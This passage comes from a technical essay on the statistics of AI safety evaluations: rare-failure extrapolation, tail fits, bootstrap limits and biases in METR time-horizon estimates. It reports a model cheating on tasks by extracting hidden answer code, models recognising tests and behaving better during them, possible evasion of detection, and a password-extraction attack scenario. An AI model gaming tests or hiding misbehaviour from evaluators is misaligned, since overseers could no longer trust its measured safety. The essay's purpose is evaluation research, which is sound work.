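Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, each based on at least five observed failures. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. The table shows five of the 12 cases in which the model wrote whole functions. Ideally, the estimate divided by the count would be 1. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified ones.

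| Direct count | Extrapolation ÷ count | Reweighting ÷ count | Also seen under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 5 in 50,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 18 in 200,192 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 20 in 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

For the model that failed 8 times in 100,000, ALE gave about 1 in 100,000. Even the upper end of the 95% interval was only about a quarter of the count, so a developer with a limit of 5 in 100,000 would have cleared a model that was counted above it. The fine-tuning had taught the model to load files with a safe function. All eight remaining failures did use that function but didn't catch one of the errors it can raise, and only one of the eight matched a program in the amplified outputs. (The benchmark's security test counts this as a failure, though it doesn't show that the code is unsafe.)

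Resampling the labelled outputs measures the noise in the failure rate and the slope. The published bands leave out any bend in the line and the uncertainty from choosing α*, and they can't include kinds of failure that don't appear in the amplified outputs. These omissions can matter more than the noise, as the failed estimate shows.

ALE also gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after seeing the direct counts for one pair of models, for which the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The rule is sensible, but it makes the comparison with direct counts slightly less independent. The comparison also covers only one base model and short pieces of code. Still, ALE saves a lot of sampling. Taking 1,024 direct samples per rate would have produced no failures for 30 of the 49 rates.

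### Extrapolating from the largest scores

Amplification estimates how often a model fails on given prompts. A widely used model will also receive prompts that are more likely to cause failure than any in its test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how high that likelihood will be for the worst of these prompts. It starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when given that prompt. These probabilities can be informative even if they are all small.

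*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out the calculation. The analyst converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores among M test prompts. The estimated share of prompts that score at least as high as the i-th highest is i/(M + 1). The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score, and extends the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

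For example, suppose the line gives a highest elicitation probability of 0.1% for 1,000 test prompts, which is a score of −1.93. Suppose also that the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 to a million prompts takes three tenfold increases, so the forecast score rises by 1.5 to −0.43, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 21%. If the score rose by only 0.3 per tenfold increase, the forecast probability would be 6%.

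Jones and colleagues also forecast how often prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability when too few test prompts exceeded it to estimate the frequency by counting. Their forecasts worked well across the settings they tried. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution were much worse because they moderately underestimated the highest scores, and a moderate error in a score causes a large error in the frequency. In the example above, an error of 0.5 in the score would change the frequency tenfold.

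The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test scores and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that produce the highest scores in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word as the elicitation probability. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

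They also built a case in which the test set is usually unrepresentative. A model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks 87% of the time, but a deployment set of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time. Bootstrapping the 44 prompts would show how much the fitted line moves when those prompts are resampled, but if none of them were an optimised attack, no replicate would contain one either.

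Errors can also make the forecast too high. With ten scores, noise in their ranks makes it slightly too high on average, and a tail that falls off faster than the line also makes it too high. Schwarzer and Niekum can't remove the noise, but they can change the shape of the tail by training the model until the forecast fits. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for this in one version of the game by sampling full replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model in none.

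### Checks on the shape of the tail

Instead of assuming a straight line, an analyst can estimate the tail's shape. Among scores above a high cut-off u, the share that exceed u by more than x is often modelled as

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the tail index. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. At ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ), a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum.

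Small errors in ξ can greatly change an extrapolated failure rate. Suppose 5% of scores exceed u, σ is 1, and failure occurs at u + 10. The failure rate is about 1 in 440,000 if ξ is 0 and about 1 in 20,000 if ξ is 0.1. If ξ is −0.1, scores cannot exceed u + 10, so the failure rate is zero.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index can reveal a difference between models whose scores are otherwise similar. The protocol, fixed before the main runs, has five checks:

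- the two models' average scores must be close;
- so must their averages over the worst tenth of scores;
- each model must have enough scores above the cut-off;
- the generalised Pareto distribution must fit those scores;
- the estimated index must barely change at nearby cut-offs.

Zhou applied them to four language models that completed 30,000 prompts each. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify scored the completions from 0 to 1.

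With 30,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs changed its tail index, ξ, by only 0.009. An earlier pilot with 2,000 prompts had suggested an increase of 0.28, but only 100 scores were above the cut-off. The usual formula for the standard error of ξ, (1 + ξ)/√n, gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the pilot's difference. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% power takes at least about 1,570 scores above the cut-off for each model, even when ξ is near zero.

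In the main runs, the four models' tail indices (ξ) were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite average, but a Detoxify score can't exceed 1, so the fit was wrong. Three of the four models also failed the goodness-of-fit check. Mistral-Nemo had the highest index, with a bootstrap interval of 1.12 to 1.30. The bootstrap measured the noise in ξ accurately enough, but it assumed a distribution that didn't describe the scores.

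Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. One pair of models still passed the first four checks at one of five cut-offs, with a difference of 0.14. It failed the fifth check because one model's index changed too much at nearby cut-offs.

The second scorer measured how improbable each completion was under another language model. This score doesn't measure toxicity and has no upper limit, but the generalised Pareto distribution didn't fit any of the models' scores. Both scorers, in their original form, therefore failed the goodness-of-fit check, though for different reasons.

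This doesn't show that the models' tails are the same. On the log-odds scale, only one pair had similar enough averages to compare at the final cut-off. Its difference was 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the protocol detects a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou also chose the log-odds scale and the final cut-off after seeing the earlier failures. But the last three checks, which don't involve comparing models, are still worth running whenever someone extrapolates a tail.

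### A theorem linking thresholds to large losses

Some arguments go further and identify crossing a capability threshold with a catastrophe. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theorem of this kind. A system has a random parameter A, such as the computing power used in training, and a critical value c. Below c the loss Y is zero, and above c the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss. The theorem assumes that, for large enough losses y,

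P(Y > y) = P(A ≥ c + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of an enormous loss would then be almost the same as the probability of crossing the threshold.

But if every loss is finite, P(Y > y) must approach zero as y grows, while the right-hand side approaches the probability of crossing, which is positive. The assumption can therefore hold only if crossing the threshold can cause an infinite loss. Perrier's own formula for a loss that follows a power law doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its offset grows with y. For example, if the loss is proportional to the distance past c, crossing c by a tiny amount does almost no harm.

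The weaker claim that a large loss is at most as likely as a crossing still holds if there is no loss below the threshold c. This bound is useful when a developer can show that a crossing is very unlikely, but Perrier has no data on any real system. Resampling measurements of A would estimate the noise in the probability of crossing, but it wouldn't test whether losses are zero below c.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for extremes

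A bootstrap replicate can't contain a score higher than the highest one observed. For a sample of n different scores, the replicate's maximum equals the observed maximum with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

which is about 63% for large n. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this to prove that the bootstrap is wrong for the maximum of uniformly distributed numbers, however many there are. The gap between the true upper limit and the observed maximum varies smoothly from sample to sample, but the bootstrap makes it exactly zero in most replicates. If the highest of 1,000 risk scores is 0.48 and the threshold is 0.50, the share of replicates with a maximum below the threshold is 100%, however likely a new sample would be to exceed 0.50.

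Smaller replicates help here, as they did for parameters at the edge of their range. If each replicate has 50 of the 1,000 scores, the highest score appears in only about 5% of replicates. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), a review, cites conditions under which the method works for a maximum, and *moonboot* (2024) describes software for it. The analyst must rescale the results to the full sample size, which requires knowing or estimating how quickly the maximum converges as the sample grows. That rate depends on the tail, so the method still needs a model of the region without data.

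Averages have the same problem when a few huge values dominate them. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.5) for any x above 1. The average loss is 3, but the variance is infinite, as it is for any tail index of 0.5 or more. The largest of 1,000 losses is typically around 100 and adds about 0.1 to the average. With a million losses, the largest is around 10,000 and adds about 0.01. The error in the average shrinks at the same rate, so a single loss still accounts for a sizeable part of it. In a bootstrap, that loss is missing from 37% of replicates and appears at least twice in 26%, so the spread of the replicates depends heavily on one observation, even with more data.

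Reweighted estimates can behave this way too, because one output may carry nearly all the weight. When Reichherzer and colleagues tried importance sampling at different amplification levels, a single output accounted for 99.1% of one estimate. At the next level they tried, that output didn't appear among the 1,024 samples, and the estimate was 283 times too low. Resampling those 1,024 outputs would not have revealed that it was missing.

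### Validation at rates that can be counted

A model can fit common events well and still be badly wrong about rare ones. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) fitted normal distributions to the paths of cars on German motorways. The fitted distributions were roughly right for deviations that occur at least 1% of the time, but the probabilities they gave for rarer deviations were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. They argue that a self-driving car needs guarantees at about one in 100 million for each ten-second prediction, because at one in 1,000 it could have a safety violation every three hours. The normal distribution would have looked adequate if it had been checked only at 1%.

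A user should therefore ask for the method to be checked at a much lower failure rate that direct counting can still measure. Suppose a method estimates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer runs 100,000 direct trials, expects ten failures, and rejects the method if there are more than 15. If the estimate is right and the trials are independent, the developer will wrongly reject the method about 5% of the time. If the true rate is three times the estimate, the method will pass only about 0.2% of the time. Extreme-value forecasts can be checked in a similar way by fitting the line to a small set of prompts and comparing its predictions with the highest scores in a much larger set.

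The check should use the same kind of failure and a similar model, and the developer should fix every setting before counting. The results should include cases where the method gave no estimate. With enough checks, the errors can provide a more realistic uncertainty band than a bootstrap. In ALE's 12 function-writing cases, the ratios of estimate to count had a geometric mean of 1.21 and typically varied by a factor of 2.36. If future errors followed a log-normal distribution with those values, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate would be about 3.4 times the estimate. Twelve cases is a small sample, and in the worst of them the count was eight times the estimate.

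The check also has to cover failure rates most of the way down to the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10 million and the developer has validated the method only down to 1 in 10,000, extrapolating across the remaining factor of 1,000 depends entirely on the statistical model. The developer should report that gap beside the estimate, because no interval computed from the data accounts for the error it could introduce.

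## Errors that resampling does not see

Resampling simulates repeating the same procedure. If the procedure contains an error, every replicate contains it too, so the replicates can give similar results that are all wrong.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. All three came from the same set of attempts and differed only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

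| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | none given |

The highest estimate across scoring rules is at least 24 times the lowest. Under METR's usual rule, the upper end of the interval is 8 times the lower end. METR's bootstrap keeps the scoring rule fixed, so the interval can't account for differences between rules.

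Suppose a safety policy set a threshold of 40 hours, a working week. Under METR's usual rule, about 97.5% of replicates would be below it. With the cheating attempts left out, the estimate is above the threshold, and judging by the lower end of the interval, about a quarter of replicates would be below it.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat.

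None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

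### Modelling choices and task lengths

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Every replicate had used the same penalty, so the intervals did not reflect the error.

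The choice of a logistic curve is also debatable. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as solved, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

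The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The bootstrap accounts for variation in which tasks are drawn, but only among tasks like those already in the suite.

METR's fit also treats the human time for each task as exact. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The times for the longest tasks are the least certain. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, said that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

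*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compared random and systematic errors in these human times. Including the random error widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The horizon's doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so a rule about growth would be less exposed to this error than a rule about a fixed number of hours. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

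Even the direction of the error is unclear. METR's attempt to correct for noisy task lengths lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Every replicate is fitted on the same assumption, so resampling does not reveal the error.

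Reanalyses disagree most about the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. For one leading model, METR's estimate was 42 minutes and the forum post's was about 5. The statistician's statistical model was similar to the post's, but gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. One likely reason for the difference is that the post treated estimated and measured human completion times alike, while the statistician handled them separately.

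METR's latest suite addresses the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended tasks, and METR estimates that some of its tasks would take humans far longer than those in the old suite. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but they are harder to time, so the results may depend more on estimated human times.

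### Differences between the test and the danger

Kaur sets out three requirements for using a test to predict a model's behaviour in deployment. The test needs enough data, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and good results must carry over to inputs outside the test. Resampling addresses only the amount of data.

**Weak elicitation** means that the test failed to bring out the model's full ability, perhaps because the model had poor tools or too little time. In a recent exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra had to break into a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes and a median of about 15 hours.

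If AISI had stopped every attempt after five hours, all 12 would have failed, and the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been 22%. That bound would have been correct for five-hour attempts but far too low for an attacker who had a day. AISI says even its actual results show only the models' minimum capabilities.

**Test detection** is a problem if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share d of the tests and never fails in those. If it fails at rate f otherwise, the measured rate is

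measured rate = f × (1 − d).

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the measured rate is 0.99%. If the model recognised 80% of the tests, the bound on f would be about 5%. If it recognised all of them, there would be no bound on f, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores suggest alignment got worse. For example, suppose two models each had a measured failure rate of 1% and failed only on tests they did not recognise. If the older one recognised 50% of tests and the newer one 80%, their real failure rates would be 2% and 5%.

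METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured because the model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A falling failure rate could therefore mean that models are behaving better or hiding bad behaviour better, and evaluators need separate evidence about whether models recognise tests to tell which.

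**Differences between test and use** can make a system look more capable than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR scored their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Overestimating capability leads to false alarms. But if the metric is a failure rate, it can be higher in messy real conditions than in the test, which would lead to false clearances.

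**A metric that doesn't track the harm** can be precise and still mislead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Models also had to design AI evaluations in METR's new suite, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An index of coding and mathematics could therefore cross a threshold meant to detect the automation of research well before models can choose and plan research themselves.

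### Adding a bias to the calculation

An analyst can account for these errors by correcting the estimate for bias. If weak elicitation made the invented system's estimate 0.03 too low, the corrected estimate would be 0.45 instead of 0.42. The margin below the threshold would then be 0.05, or one standard error, and the probability of being below the threshold would drop from 94.5% to 84%.

If the size and direction of the bias are unknown, the analyst can treat it as random by drawing a bias from a chosen distribution in each replicate, adding it to the metric, and comparing the sum with the threshold. With a normal distribution centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the total standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071, and the probability that the metric has crossed its threshold is 87%.

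The last column below applies the cost rule with a cost ratio of 10, which clears the system if the probability of being below the threshold is at least 10/11 (90.9%).

| Assumed bias | Probability of being below | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | clear |
| Estimate 0.03 too low | 84% | don't clear |
| Estimate 0.08 too low | 50% | don't clear |
| Random, average 0, spread 0.05 | 87% | don't clear |
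| Random, average 0.03 too low, spread 0.05 | 76% | don't clear |

Adding tasks reduces the sampling error but not the bias, so in a large test the bias can matter far more. With ten times as many tasks, the standard error would be 0.016, and a bootstrap without a bias term would give a probability above 99.99%. Including the random bias would lower the probability to 93.6%, and adding still more tasks could never raise it above 94.5%.

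The analyst should estimate the average and spread of the bias from data if possible. A developer could repeat a sample of earlier evaluations with better tools and longer time limits, and record how much each score rose. If the same bias affects both the metric and an estimated threshold, the analyst should add the same draw to both.

### Tipping points

Often there are no data on the bias, but the analyst can still calculate how large it would have to be to reverse the decision. Statisticians call this tipping-point analysis and use it, for example, to check whether missing data could change the conclusion of a clinical trial.

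The tipping point, the error in the estimate that would reverse the decision, depends on the decision rule. For a developer who compares only the estimate with the threshold, the decision would reverse if the estimate were 0.08 too low. On a test of 97 tasks, better elicitation would have to turn about 8 of the 56 failed tasks into successes. An expert who reads the transcripts can judge whether that is plausible. Under the cost rule, the tipping point is only 0.013, so one or two more successes would reverse the decision to clear the system. The guarded rule doesn't clear the system, but it would if the estimate were just over 0.002 too high.

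When a test has no failures, the tipping point can be the share of trials that the model recognised as tests. If the limit were 5%, the 300 clean trials would support clearance unless that share exceeded about 80%.

Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, so an error of a factor of 1.5 would be enough to reach the hypothetical eight-hour threshold. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3. An error that large may or may not be likely, but the conclusion that Opus 4.5 is below eight hours depends on fairly accurate human times.

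Checking each bias separately against its tipping point can miss the combined effect of several. If weak elicitation lowers an estimate by 0.03, test detection by 0.03 and lenient grading by 0.02, the estimate is 0.08 too low in total, even though none of the three alone would reverse the bare comparison with the threshold.

### Results under alternative assumptions

When an error comes from a choice between methods, a table of results is clearer than a single bias term. METR published enough alternatives for Opus 4.6 to make one, again with a hypothetical threshold of eight hours:

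| Assumption | Time horizon | Compared with eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual calculation | 11 h 59 min | above |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | above |
| Same curve steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | above |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | below |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | below |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | below |

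All of these estimates are within the usual 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. For this model, unlike for GPT-5.6 Sol, sampling error is larger than the differences between methods. But the alternatives all lower the estimate, and a larger suite wouldn't necessarily remove the differences between them.

The rows aren't equally credible. Counting every short task as solved was a check on the curve, not a proposed method. Using the same steepness for every model predicted held-out results best, so that row deserves more weight. METR considers the noise correction very uncertain and puts the reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. It therefore makes little sense to average the six rows or to treat their range as a confidence interval.

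As with repeated tests, the developer should choose the main method in advance and publish the other rows with it. Anthropic's slope ratio needs similar treatment because it depends on the breakpoint. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate for a break in October 2025 as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included recent unreleased models.

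### Whether to put a number on the bias

One objection to bias terms is that analysts often invent them. The 87% in the example depends on a spread of 0.05 that isn't based on data. A spread of 0.02 would give 93%, and 0.10 would give 76%. Reporting "87%" makes a guess look like a measurement, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to guess a small spread.

Leaving the bias out is also a guess, because it assumes that the bias has an average and a spread of zero. METR's correction and its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence that the bias can be far from zero. This is good reason to think that 94.5% is too confident, but no reason to prefer 87% to 93% or 76%.

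A developer who has measured the bias should include it in the probability. Otherwise it is better to report the 94.5%, say that it covers only sampling error, and give the tipping point next to it. Under the cost rule above, for example, a random bias with a spread of more than about 0.033 would reverse the decision. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the spread is likely to be larger than that, without agreeing on a distribution for the bias.

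### What to report

A reader can check a claim that a system is below its threshold if the developer states five things. The examples are for the invented system.

- **The resampling unit**, with the number of units and of runs per unit. Here it is the task, with 97 tasks tried once each.
- **The treatment of the threshold.** Here the developer chose 0.50 before the test and treats it as exact. For an estimated threshold, the developer should give its standard error and say whether the resampling was joint.
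- **The decision rule**, including the cost ratio or confidence level. Here the developer clears the system if the probability of being above the threshold is at most 1/11.
- **The number of failures seen**, or of dangerous tasks solved if the metric measures capability. Here it is about 41 of 97. If it is zero, the developer should give an exact upper bound instead of a share of replicates.
- **The bias that would reverse the decision**, in units that an expert can judge. Here an estimate that is 0.013 too low would be enough, which is one or two more solved tasks.
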